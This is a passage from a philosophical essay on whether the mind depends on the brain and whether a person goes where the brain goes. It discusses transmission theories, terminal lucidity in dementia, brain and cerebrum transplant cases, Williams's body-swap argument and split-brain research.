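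The philosopher Stephen Braude suggests another way a person might survive death. Perhaps brain damage can harm a mind only while it has a body. He compares the mind to audio equipment that sounds better on its battery than on mains power, and that a power surge can harm only while it is plugged in. Gennaro and Fishman reply that we know what batteries are and can test equipment that runs on one, but have never found a mind running on anything except a brain. Braude also needs to explain how someone who lost their memories to dementia would get them back after death.

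### Correlation and causation

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, by Marco Masi, argues that the effects of brain lesions don't show that the brain produces the mind. Masi accepts that brain damage can severely impair thinking, but says that materialists who draw this conclusion from it are mistaking correlation for causation. Two things can go together without one causing the other, as when cocks crow before sunrise.

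Neuroscientists have better evidence than that, because they can intervene. If silencing the cocks stopped the sunrise, we would have to reconsider what causes it. The researchers who cooled parts of cats' brains chose which part to cool and when, and the abilities the cats lost depended on the part cooled. Surgeons can make a patient see a flash of light by applying an electric current to the brain.

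Masi's own example also involves causation. Breaking a prism causes the coloured beams to disappear, although the prism never produced any light. So the objection is better stated as the claim that a cause need not be a producer. That is correct, and it refutes the view that lesions logically prove that the mind is the brain. Gennaro and Fishman make the weaker claim that dependence on the brain is the best explanation of the evidence, so a critic needs a rival that explains it at least as well.

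Masi argues that the brain only transmits the mind, citing cases that seem awkward for materialists, such as people with hydrocephalus or only one hemisphere. He thinks materialists need too many separate explanations for these cases, whereas transmission explains them all.

A single explanation is an advantage only if it accounts for the details. After hemispherectomies, for example, children with cortical dysplasia had much lower IQs than those with Rasmussen's encephalitis. The claim that the mind comes through the brain doesn't explain this difference. A transmission theorist could say that dysplasia had also damaged the remaining hemisphere, which transmits the mind, but materialists give the same explanation except that they think the hemisphere produces the mind.

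Masi also discusses patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, to control epilepsy. These patients say they still feel like one person, and their relatives notice no change in their personality. Masi infers that the unity of consciousness doesn't come from the brain's ability to combine information. But in one experiment that Gennaro and Fishman describe, a patient saw a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. He drew the dollar sign with his left hand, then said he had drawn a question mark. Usually only the left hemisphere can speak, so "I feel like one person" may be a report from that hemisphere about itself. Such a report can't rule out a second stream of consciousness, just as an amputee's report can't rule out experiences in the lost toe.

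### Psychedelic drugs and the turnover of proteins

Masi's argument from psychedelic drugs is more original. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, and scanned their brains. Blood flow fell in several areas, and it fell most in the people who reported the most intense experiences. Masi thinks a materialist should have expected the opposite. The result reminded the researchers of the novelist Aldous Huxley's suggestion that the brain is a "reducing valve" that normally keeps out most of a universal mind.

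But materialists don't have to believe that more brain activity means more consciousness. During a major epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person is unconscious. Consciousness may depend on the pattern of activity, as the studies of slow waves in isolated hemispheres also suggest. The results also vary with the drug and the method. In a 2016 study by Carhart-Harris and colleagues, LSD increased blood flow in the visual cortex, with the largest increases in people who had the strongest visual hallucinations.

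Huxley's theory is also close to the opposite of James's. James supposed that the barrier sinks lowest when the brain is "in full activity" and lets little through during heavy sleep. If intense experiences support the transmission theory whether brain activity rises or falls, they can't be strong evidence for it.

Gennaro and Fishman argue that if the brain filters the mind, brain damage should improve people's mental abilities. That follows from Huxley's version of the filter idea but not from James's. Brain damage does occasionally improve an ability. In 1998 Bruce Miller and colleagues described several people who developed a talent for art as dementia destroyed the front of their brains, but far more often people with dementia only lose abilities.

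Masi's argument about memory starts from a study suggesting that the brain replaces 3 to 4 percent of its protein each day, and so all of it within about five weeks. Many neuroscientists think that memories depend on the strength of the connections between neurons, which are partly made of protein. Masi asks how such connections could hold a memory for fifty years. One answer is that a pattern can outlast its materials. A choir can keep singing the same carol every Christmas after all its original members have left, if new members learn it from the old ones. Neuroscientists don't fully understand how neurons do something similar. But even if memories are not stored in these connections, they could still be in DNA or some other part of the cell, as Masi accepts.

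### Lucidity shortly before death

A few people with severe dementia suddenly become able to hold a conversation. Scientific American's *“Awakenings” in Advanced Dementia Patients Hint at Untapped Brain Reserves* describes an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease who had not spoken or responded to her family for years. One day she chatted with her granddaughter, asked about other relatives and gave some advice. She died the following week. If the disease had destroyed the parts of her brain that produced her mind, it is hard to see how her mind could have come back.

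Batthyány and Greyson (2021), in *Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death*, collected 124 reports of such episodes through an online survey of nurses, relatives and other carers. About two thirds of the patients had been unresponsive or unconscious most of the time. The carers reported that 79 percent spoke clearly and almost normally during the episode. Half of the episodes lasted less than about an hour. Of the 123 patients whose time of death was known, 69 died within a day and another 28 within three days.

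The survey can't be used to estimate how common these episodes are, because it collected details only from people who had seen one. More than a third of the respondents had found it through lectures or publications on "terminal" lucidity, so they may have been especially likely to report episodes close to death. Respondents answered from memory, up to a year after the episode, and only 17 cases came with medical records or a second witness. Batthyány and Greyson point out that professional carers gave much the same answers as relatives, which makes it less likely that grieving families invented the details.

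Other studies give very different rates:

| Study | Who reported | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice in New Zealand, 2009 | A doctor who followed 100 deaths in a row | 6 patients became lucid in their last 48 hours |
| Hospital in South Korea, 2020 | Researchers searching the records of 338 deaths | 6 patients |
| American survey, 2021 | Family carers of people with dementia | 62 percent had seen an episode, but only 10 percent of episodes were in the last week of life |
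| New York study, 2025 | Carers who kept a log | 93 of 151 patients had at least one episode |

The third study, *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity* (Kim, Griffin and colleagues, 2021), counts against a special link between lucidity and dying. In the fourth, *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025), carers wrote down episodes as they happened, so the study relied less on memory. However, only about one in nine eligible patients took part, and carers who had already seen a lucid moment may have been keener to join. The episodes recorded also included less dramatic events, such as communicating without words. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries and changes of medication.

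The evidence depends heavily on how an episode is defined. Gallardo, Rudnisky and Coni (2026), in *Lucidity*, reviewed 19 publications and found that definitions differed and that families reported many more episodes than staff did. In one Japanese study, only one of the 443 events that staff reported met the definition. Relatives spend longer with the patient and can recognise a private joke, but they also have more reason to hope for improvement. Gallardo and colleagues conclude that the episodes are real but that nobody has yet measured what happens in the brain during one.

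If the most striking reports are accurate, the woman with Alzheimer's disease talked to her granddaughter, which required her brain to control her mouth and tongue. She also had to hear the questions and find the words. So whether her brain produced her mind or transmitted it, much of her brain must have started working again. Similarly, if a television that has shown nothing for years suddenly gives a perfect picture, the set was less badly broken than we thought.

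Many dementia researchers draw this conclusion about the brain. Duke University School of Medicine's *When the Fog Lifts* quotes one as saying that these patients evidently still had their memories and "just couldn't access them". Dementia kills neurons, but it also stops surviving ones from working together, and this second kind of damage may sometimes be reversible for a while. Nobody has shown that this is what happens, but it would fit the triggers in the New York study, since a change of medication can plausibly affect how neurons work but can't bring dead ones back within an hour.

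The evidence would instead favour transmission if a patient talked sensibly about the past while recordings showed that the brain areas needed for speech and memory were inactive. Materialists would have no good explanation for this. Transmission theorists would still have to explain how the patient could physically speak, but they would at least have predicted that the mind can continue after the brain stops working.

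### What a flexible theory costs

We can compare theories by how strongly each one predicted the evidence. Before anyone had studied brain injuries, a person could have imagined four possible effects. Damage might block the expression of thoughts without changing the thoughts themselves, improve the mind by removing a filter, dim the whole mind evenly, or change particular abilities and traits depending on its location. Neurologists found roughly the last of these.

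Suppose we start by giving production and transmission equal chances, and divide transmission into four versions that each predict a different result. Under each theory, the result it predicts has a probability of 90 percent, and the other three results split the remaining 10 percent equally. These numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability before the evidence | Probability it gave to what neurologists found | Probability after the evidence |
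|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 50% | 90% | 78% |
| Transmission, damage blocks expression | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Transmission, damage removes a filter | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Transmission, damage dims everything | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Transmission, damage changes particular abilities and traits | 12.5% | 90% | 20% |

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of production is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.125 × 0.033) ≈ 0.78.

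The last version of transmission fits the evidence exactly as well as production does, but it is still less probable because it started out that way. Nothing in the general idea of transmission favoured it over the other three versions, so anyone who adopts it after seeing the evidence is making an extra assumption. James did this when he accepted the findings of brain science and then described a kind of transmission that would fit them.

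The calculation may favour production too much. A materialist might also have expected damage to dim everything evenly, since Lashley thought that the location of damage in a rat's cortex hardly mattered, and he presumably believed that the cortex produced the rat's behaviour. If we lower the probability of the evidence under production from 90 percent to 50, the final probability of production is 67 percent instead of 78. The starting probability matters even more. A reader who is convinced that matter can't produce experience might give production only a 10 percent chance at the start. With the original 90 percent prediction, the evidence should still raise that to about 29 percent.

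More lesion studies of the same kind won't distinguish the production theory from the last version of the transmission theory, because both predict the same results. F. C. S. Schiller, a philosopher whom James quotes in his notes, claimed that no evidence for materialism could affect his version of the transmission theory. He meant this as a point in its favour, but no particular result can support a theory that would fit any result.

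Transmission theorists could gain support by making a risky prediction that proves correct. In a study published in 2023, Sam Parnia and colleagues tried to show pictures on a screen near the heads of people whose hearts had stopped in hospital, and to play them words through headphones. If minds can perceive when the brain is barely working, some survivors might have described the pictures. None of the 28 survivors interviewed did, although one identified the words. With so few survivors, this is weak evidence against the prediction, but a series of correct descriptions under strict conditions would have been strong evidence for it.

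### Where a transmitted mind would be

Property dualists accept that experiences depend entirely on a working brain, so they don't need to claim that the brain only transmits the mind. They can say that an experience of red is in the brain, much as a stone's colour is where the stone is.

Substance dualists, who think the mind is a separate non-physical thing, can't say this if they take "non-physical" to mean outside space. Such a mind would be in neither the brain nor the toe. The second half of step (4), that consciousness is not in the toes, would be true, but only because consciousness, like the number seven, would have no location at all. These dualists could still say, as Euler did, that the mind acts at a certain place. That place would be the brain, and the mind would no longer act on the amputated foot in Descartes's example.

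The transmission theory doesn't settle where experiences are. In a church organ, the air comes from the air chest, but the note sounds in the pipe. If a person's consciousness is like the note, it could be in the brain even though its source is somewhere else. To deny this, a transmission theorist would have to say that the experience itself, and not just its source, is outside the brain.

The transmission theory also needs to explain why the channel is the brain rather than, say, the toe. An engineer can explain why a radio picks up a station with its tuning circuit and not its handle. James called brains the thin places in the veil but didn't explain what makes a place thin. The answer can't just be "nervous tissue", because the cerebellum is nervous tissue and people without one are conscious.

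Materialists can't fully explain why some brain activity produces experience and some doesn't. But they have theories about which kinds of connection and activity matter, and researchers can test at least some of the theories' predictions. A transmission theorist could adopt any of these theories and say that the activity it identifies transmits consciousness. The explanation for why the toe doesn't transmit consciousness would then be that it lacks the necessary connections and activity, as in the materialist account, and the separate source of consciousness would play no part in the explanation.

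## Whether a person goes where the brain goes

According to step (5) of the argument about brains and toes, a person goes where that person's consciousness goes, and so goes with the brain. Someone could accept that consciousness is in the brain and still reject this step. A tenor's voice comes from his larynx, but if surgeons put his larynx into another man's throat, nobody would say that the tenor had moved. To test the step, we need to know what makes someone the same person over time.

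### "No longer Gage"

People use "the same person" in at least two ways. If you paint your front door red, it looks different, but it is still one and the same door. Philosophers call this numerical identity. They call two copies of today's newspaper qualitatively identical, because the copies are exactly alike even though there are two of them.

When Phineas Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage", they meant that his character had changed, not that he had died in the explosion and a stranger had taken over his body. The man who drove stagecoaches in Chile was the same man who had once been a railway foreman. *One—But Not the Same* makes a similar point about a story by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in which a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer and becomes a general late in life. We might hesitate to call the general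 the same person as the boy, but once we use "he" for all three, we are treating them as one individual.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied what makes a patient seem like a different person. They surveyed 248 people from online support groups, mostly patients' spouses and partners. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain and can make people dishonest, tactless or cold. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

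| Question (average answers) | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = they change who the person is) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
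| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5, higher = more) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The three illnesses disrupted daily life about equally, so severity can't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed. Strohminger and Nichols also asked how much each patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and in 15 traits that have little to do with morality, such as curiosity and humour. Moral change was by far the best predictor of how different the patient seemed. Its standardised coefficient was 0.73, so an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, other things being equal. The coefficient for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

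The same relative judged both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife whose husband had become cruel might have given harsh answers to both sets of questions. The result for memory is also less clear than it looks, because among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change. With only 114 patients, this could be chance or a real effect.

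These answers are mostly about personality. A woman who says her husband sometimes seems like a stranger presumably doesn't think he has died, and she may be looking after him because he is the man she married. So when brain damage makes someone seem like a different person, this doesn't show that another individual has replaced them. Changes in character can't establish step (5), because that step is about which individual is there.

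### Brown's brain in Robinson's body

No living person's brain and body have yet been separated, so philosophers imagine cases in which they are. Locke supposed that the soul of a prince, with the consciousness of the prince's past life, entered the body of a cobbler whose own soul had just left. He thought anyone could see that the result would be the same person as the prince, responsible only for the prince's actions, but he denied that it would be the same man.

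In 1963 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a case in which a brain, rather than a soul, moves to another body. Surgeons remove the brains of two men, Brown and Robinson, to operate on them, and by mistake Brown's brain ends up in Robinson's head. The patient with Brown's body dies. The survivor, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, is astonished by his body. He says his name is Brown, recognises Brown's wife and can describe Brown's past in detail. Shoemaker thought we would be strongly inclined to say that he is Brown.

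If he is, a brain transplant is very different from a liver transplant. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) repeat the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that the brain is the only organ it is better to donate than to receive. They also cite research suggesting that children don't think a brain transplant changes who someone is until they learn that the brain is where the mind is. The intuition about Brownson therefore seems to depend on believing something like step (4). People who thought, as Aristotle did, that the heart was the centre of perception might have worried more about heart transplants.

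The usual explanation of Brownson is the psychological view of identity, that a person persists through continuity of memory, character and other mental features. Reid's general shows why this continuity can't just mean remembering. Reid supposed that the officer who captured the flag remembered being flogged as a boy, and that he later became a general who remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. If identity depended only on direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Modern versions of the view therefore require only a chain of overlapping connections linking each stage of a life to the next.

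On the psychological view, Brown goes with his brain because of what it contains. If the surgeons had accidentally wiped all his memories and character from it before putting it in Robinson's head, Brown would not have survived, even if the brain went on to have experiences. Supporters of this view therefore accept step (5) only for a brain that keeps its contents. Some also think that a person could go where the brain doesn't. Shoemaker later imagined a machine that copies one brain's states into another and erases the original. As Olson (2015) explains in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, "broad" psychological views imply that the person moves with the copied states, while "narrow" ones require something physical to carry the person's mental capacities throughout.

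### If we are animals

Animalism, defended by Eric Olson, Peter van Inwagen and Paul Snowdon among others, is the view that each of us is a human organism and persists as organisms do. Olson's main argument starts from the fact that there is a human animal wherever you are. It has your brain and behaves exactly as you do, so it would be strange if it couldn't think. But if it thinks and isn't you, two thinkers are reading this sentence, and you could never find out which one you are. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. Snowdon pointed out that such an animal would meet Locke's definition of a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places.

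Some animalists can agree with Shoemaker about Brownson. The whole brain includes the brainstem, which helps keep the organism alive by controlling breathing and other vital functions. Van Inwagen thinks that if surgeons removed someone's whole brain and kept it alive, the animal might shrink to the size of a brain, much as it can shrink by losing its legs. Brown, the animal, could then go with his brain. Francescotti (2021) therefore suggests that animalists have more trouble with a transplant of only the cerebrum, because it is much less plausible that a cerebrum alone is an animal.

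Suppose surgeons move Anna's cerebrum into the skull of Beth, whose own cerebrum they have destroyed. Anna's body still has its brainstem and goes on breathing. The patient with Beth's body wakes up, seems to remember Anna's life and asks to see Anna's children. Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, accepts animalism's implication that the surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant. On this view, Anna is the patient left without a cerebrum and will never wake up, while Beth has Anna's cerebrum and wrongly believes she is Anna. Olson admits that this "just sounds wrong" to most people.

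Families sometimes describe real patients in a way that fits the psychological view better. Nancy Cruzan suffered severe brain damage in a car accident in January 1983 and lived in a vegetative state until she died in December 1990. On her gravestone, her parents wrote that she "departed" on the day of the accident and was "at peace" on the day she died. But grieving parents may write this without holding any theory of identity, and hers evidently thought that someone was not at peace until 1990.

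Olson has tried to explain why the animalist description sounds wrong. He says that in ordinary life, anyone with your memories and character is the same animal as you, so we treat these as proof of identity even in imaginary cases where they aren't. The British philosopher Derek Parfit objected that almost any theory could be defended this way. Someone might claim that a person persists only as long as their fingerprints do. If we replied that people would survive having their fingertips reshaped, the fingerprint theorist could say that we are misled because people normally keep their fingerprints. Parfit's objection is fair, because Olson has explained only how the intuition could be mistaken. He still needs a separate reason to think it is, such as the argument about the two thinkers.

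In *The Transplant Intuition as an Argument for the Biological Approach*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2023) argues, by contrast, that what we know about brain death forces a choice. We should either reject the intuition that we would go with our cerebrum or accept that the psychological view can't account for what matters in survival. Its seeming ability to do so has been one of the view's main attractions.

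Other animalists question whether the transplant would move the subject of the experiences. *Personal Identity and the Self*, a survey of the debate, mentions animalists who suspect that psychology matters to whether an organism persists. If Merker is right that the upper brainstem can support a simple kind of consciousness, Anna's body might still feel hunger or pain without its cerebrum. The patient who received Anna's cerebrum would still have Beth's brainstem, and so perhaps Beth's most basic feelings. Some animalists infer that Beth would be the one experiencing Anna's memories.

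This reply relies on a disputed theory of the brainstem and on the assumption that memories belong to whoever has the most basic feelings. But it shows that step (5) is incomplete. If an ordinary person's consciousness depends on the brainstem, thalamus and cortex working together, and a surgeon separates them, "the person goes with the brain" doesn't specify which part the person goes with.

### A cerebrum kept alive in a vat

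The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a harder problem for animalists by imagining the operation stopped halfway, with Anna's cerebrum alive and conscious in a vat. Its being conscious is a large assumption, since slow waves in isolated hemispheres suggest that the vat would need to replace signals from the brainstem and thalamus. But if there are thoughts in the vat, someone is presumably having them, and Johnston calls this someone a remnant person.

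Most animalists think Anna is the living body in the bed, so the remnant person seems to be somebody else. If the remnant person existed before the operation, there were two people inside Anna's skin. If not, the surgeons created a person by cutting away the flesh that had kept the cerebrum alive. This person also seems to stop existing when they put the cerebrum into Beth's head, so giving her a body would kill her.

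Olson considers several replies:

| Who is thinking in the vat? | Problem |
|---|---|
| Anna, who has shrunk to a cerebrum | The body in the bed is still a living animal, so the surgeons have created a new animal by removing an organ from an old one |
| Anna, who is in the bed but thinks with a cerebrum that is no longer part of her | If the cerebrum stays in the vat long enough, its new thoughts will be about itself and not about Anna |
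| The cerebrum, which became a person when it left the skull | It is hard to see how a skull and a body could have stopped it thinking |
| Nobody, because a detached cerebrum is not a single object | We need a reason to believe in animals but not in cerebrums |

In the second reply, the philosopher Rory Madden argues that we should interpret the thoughts in the vat in whatever way makes the most of them knowledge. The thought "I went to school in Leeds" is true of Anna but not of a cerebrum, so it is probably Anna's thought. Van Inwagen can give the last reply because he thinks particles make up a larger object only when their activity amounts to a life. On his view, animals exist, but tables and detached cerebrums don't. Olson says he wishes he had a better answer than any of these.

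He adds that many of his opponents face the same problem. One popular alternative to animalism is that Anna and her body are two things made of the same matter, like a statue and its lump of clay. Someone who holds this view has to explain why a cerebrum makes up a person in a vat but not in a head. If it does so in both places, a normal human being contains a second, smaller person.

Parfit thought he could avoid these problems by denying that we are human beings. In his last writings on the subject, he argued that each of us is the conscious, thinking and controlling part of a human being. On this view, Anna would have been in her skull all along, and the surgeons would move her to the vat and then to Beth's head without creating or destroying anyone. An animal would think only in the sense of having a part that thinks, just as a locomotive is powerful because it has a powerful engine.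 The view also fits conjoined twins with two heads on what may be one organism, whom almost everyone counts as two people.

Parfit's view implies that Anna is a few inches tall and that her family have never seen her. He replied that people can say "I" when they mean something attached to them, as when someone whose trousers are muddy says "I'm covered in mud". Olson also doesn't think Anna's size is much of an objection, and is more concerned about what happens when the brain stops working. If Anna is her brain, and a hospital keeps it in a jar of formaldehyde after her death, then Anna is in the jar. Parfit could say that Anna is only the working brain and stopped existing when it stopped working. But then, while she was alive, her skull contained both a brain and a working brain, made of the same matter and apparently thinking the same thoughts. This is much the same problem that Parfit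 raised against animalists.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a similar position, which he calls the embodied mind account. He thinks that we are minds, and that a mind persists as long as enough of the brain survives and can still produce consciousness. On the psychological view, a man who has lost all his memories and character to dementia may no longer exist. McMahan thinks the man still exists if he can feel anything. Of these views, McMahan's supports step (5) most directly, because it implies that a person goes wherever the parts of the brain that produce consciousness go, whatever memories or character traits those parts hold.

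### One operation described twice

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave reasons to distrust our reactions to all such cases. He imagined a machine that takes the information out of the brains of two people, A and B, and puts each person's information into the other's brain. Before the operation, A and B learn that one of the two bodies will afterwards receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each must choose, selfishly, which body gets which.

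Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures B's body and pays A's. The person in B's body will remember A's request and complain that this is not what he chose. The person in A's body will remember being B and be delighted. It seems natural to say that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A chose wisely.

Williams then describes part of the operation differently. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you won't remember this warning, and then that you won't remember anything about your life. Finally he says that you will have another person's memories instead. Williams thinks none of this would or should make you less afraid, since you would be expecting both torture and madness. But this is what happens to A in the first story. To find where the fear should stop, Williams imagines that A faces torture after each of these operations:

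1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. A gets a new character and false memories of a life nobody has lived.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. The machine copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine also puts A's memories and character into B.

It seems clear that A should be afraid in the first case, and each change after that looks too small to give him a reason to stop being afraid. The last change only adds something that happens to B, and doesn't affect A's body at all. But the sixth operation is the original body swap, in which A seemed to have no reason to worry about the body he had left.

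Williams objected that calling the middle cases borderline, as some cases of baldness are, gives A nothing he can use. A can fear that the pain will be his, or hope that it will be someone else's, but he can't prepare himself for pain that is neither definitely his nor definitely not his. Williams was unsure which choice would be wise. He hesitantly suggested that A, if choosing selfishly, should pass the pain to the person with B's body, but he called even this choice risky. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on Williams's observation that people who imagine the case from outside tend to think the person goes with the memories, while people who imagine it happening to them tend to think they stay with the body.

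Williams's machine moves information and leaves both brains where they are. When A fears torture in the second story, the body he fears for still contains his own brain. His fear is evidence against the psychological view, but it doesn't favour animalism over McMahan's account, since A's brain and the rest of the animal stay together. To decide between those two views, we would have to ask whether A should fear the torture of his body if surgeons had first moved his cerebrum elsewhere.

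### What people say about these cases

Psychologists have asked non-philosophers about similar stories. Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips (2005) described a man who has an accident, after which doctors move his brain into a new body. People tended to agree that the patient was still the same man if his memories survived in the brain, but not if they were lost. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues report the same pattern for a story in which a man's brain goes into a robot. These answers favour the psychological view over a plain reading of step (5), because the participants didn't think that having the same brain was enough to make someone the same person.

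In *Intuitions about personal identity*, Nichols and Bruno tested Williams's claim that people's judgments depend on how a case is described. When they asked in general terms what a future person would need to be you, more than 70 percent of participants mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality. More than 80 percent rejected the idea that someone with none of their memories could be them. Nichols and Bruno then told participants to imagine an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by a series of painful injections. Most participants agreed that "you will feel the pain".

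Tierney and colleagues found a similar split by changing what people believed about themselves. Some participants read that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the end of university, and others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about change thought they would deserve less punishment now if they had cheated in an exam a year ago. But in another group of 132 people, reading about change made no significant difference to how anxious they would be about a future root canal. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people use two ideas of the self, one based on psychological traits and one closer to the idea of a living body.

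The question's wording may explain some of this. "Will it still be him?" can ask whether the patient is the same individual or whether he has the same personality, as with Gage. *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, doubts that experiments like theirs can distinguish these meanings, and reports new evidence that people do not treat psychological continuity as necessary for identity. The statement "you will feel the pain" has a similar weakness, because calling the patient "you" encourages participants to assume that they will still be there.

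The case for step (5) rests largely on the claim that it is obvious who Brownson is. People's judgements about such cases are much less stable than we would expect if the answer were obvious, although a majority vote couldn't tell us whether he is Brown.

### Dividing a brain

Patients who have had hemispherectomies show that a person can live with only one hemisphere, whether it is the left or the right. Philosophers have therefore asked what would happen if surgeons moved Anna's left hemisphere into Beth's head and Anna's right hemisphere into Clare's. If both operations worked, two women would wake up and each would think she was Anna.

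They can't both be right. If Anna were both the woman with Beth's body and the woman with Clare's body, those two women would be the same person. But one of them could be asleep in Paris while the other was swimming in Rome. Choosing one seems arbitrary, since each has half of Anna's cerebrum and, we are supposing, all her memories. The remaining possibility is that Anna is neither, even though she would have survived if just one of the operations had worked.

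Supporters of the psychological view usually accept this and add a condition, that a person survives only if nobody else is continuous with them in the same way. Anna then wakes up in Beth's body only if the transplant of her other hemisphere fails. Parfit thought this strange result showed that identity is not what matters. He argued that if the first operation gives Anna everything she wanted from survival, the success of the second can't make the outcome as bad as death. David Lewis proposed instead that two people had shared Anna's body all along and that the surgeons only separated them.

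Olson uses this case to defend animalism. The intuition about a single transplant seems to rely on the principle that anyone who has your mental life must be you. If the principle fails when two people have your mental life, as most of his opponents accept, it can't show that Anna went with her cerebrum when there was only one. This weakens the argument from transplants but doesn't refute it, because someone could hold that the principle fails only when more than one person has your mental life.

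The imagined operation is also less symmetrical than it sounds. In most adults only the left hemisphere can produce fluent speech, so the woman with the right one might struggle to say who she was. Each hemisphere would also need Beth's or Clare's working brainstem, because surgeons couldn't cut Anna's in half and expect both halves to work.

Real hemispherectomies give step (5) only limited support. Nobody thinks the child who wakes up after the operation is a new child, so a person can evidently survive with half a cerebrum. But the remaining hemisphere stays in the same body with the same brainstem, and the child usually keeps much of the same memory and character, so animalists, supporters of the psychological view and McMahan would all expect the child to survive. They would disagree only if the removed half went on living in someone else.

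Surgeons have come closer to dividing a mind by cutting the corpus callosum, as they did to the patient who drew a dollar sign but said he had drawn a question mark. The American neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began experiments on such patients in the 1960s. In *Divided minds and the nature of persons*, Parfit (1987) took the results to show that one human being can have two separate streams of consciousness at once. He thought this counted against the idea that a single indivisible self holds each person's experiences together.

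Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) questioned that interpretation after testing two patients. Both patients could correctly report a shape anywhere in their field of view, by speaking or with either hand, but they could not tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Critics replied that each hemisphere can control some movements on both sides of the body, and that one can pick up hints from the other, for example by noticing where the eyes move. The patients also had many years to adapt. Two streams of consciousness that cooperate well could therefore produce a single set of correct answers.

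The effects of the surgery also depend on how much of the corpus callosum the surgeons cut. Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025) scanned patients after such operations and found that a complete cut greatly reduced coordination between the hemispheres. In a patient who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back, the hemispheres still worked together much as they do in healthy people. Findings from one "split-brain" patient may therefore not apply to another.

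These findings support the claim that the unity of a person's experience depends on connections in the brain, but we can't determine from them how many people there are. Even if a patient has two streams of consciousness, the family still treats the patient as one person. If the family is right, we can't count people by counting streams. Step (5) is worded as if each person always had exactly one consciousness.

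### Everything except the toe

Parfit's claim that a part of you does your thinking raises the question of whether other parts of you, such as all of you except a toe, are conscious too. If a surgeon amputates Anna's left big toe, the rest of her body is clearly conscious afterwards. Losing the toe can't have made it conscious, since the toe wasn't stopping it from thinking. It already had a working brain, heart and lungs before the operation, so it seems to have been conscious then too. But it wasn't Anna then, because she still had all ten toes.

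The same reasoning applies to every other toe. We can include or leave out each of the ten separately, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 things in Anna's chair that differ only in their toes, counting her whole body. Each has the brain it needs for thinking. The ancient Greek philosopher Chrysippus discussed a similar puzzle, in which Theon is all of a man called Dion except one foot.

Van Inwagen answers that before the amputation there is no such thing as Anna-except-the-toe. The particles in that region don't have a life of their own, so they don't make up an object. But for the same reason he has to deny that toes exist, and most people are more certain that they have toes than of any theory about parts.

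Another answer is that a large part of a person doesn't count as a person, a view the philosopher Michael Burke has defended for heads and brains. Similarly, we don't count a house minus one brick as a second house on the same plot. This rule gives us the right number of people, but it gives us the right number of thinkers only if we add that Anna-except-the-toe isn't conscious. Whether Anna-except-the-toe was conscious would then depend on whether a toe was attached to it.

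Lewis suggested that we ordinarily count things as one when they overlap almost completely. For example, we count one cloud in the sky even though many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be that cloud. On this view, there are many thinkers in Anna's chair, but they are so nearly the same that it is true for everyday purposes to say there is one.

Parfit needs a stricter answer, because he thinks that Anna is much smaller than her body. Olson argues that Parfit must rely on the principle that a true thinker consists only of things directly involved in its thinking. Anna's toes aren't directly involved, so neither they nor anything that includes them, such as her whole body, could be the thinker. But Olson doubts that anyone can say what "directly involved" means. Anna couldn't think without her heart, which supplies her brain with blood. If we leave out the heart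 because it only helps, we may have to leave out parts of the brain too. Some neurons are active when Anna pictures a friend's face, and others when she tries to remember the friend's name. By the same principle, one part of her would do the picturing and another the remembering, and nothing would do both.

Olson's argument is a problem for Parfit's claim that Anna is a particular small part of her body, but it doesn't show that the toe thinks. While Anna's brain stays in her head, it makes little practical difference which of the overlapping thinkers she is, because they all go to the same places and feel the same pains. But in a transplant, Anna would go with her cerebrum if she is the part that thinks and stay behind if she is the whole animal.
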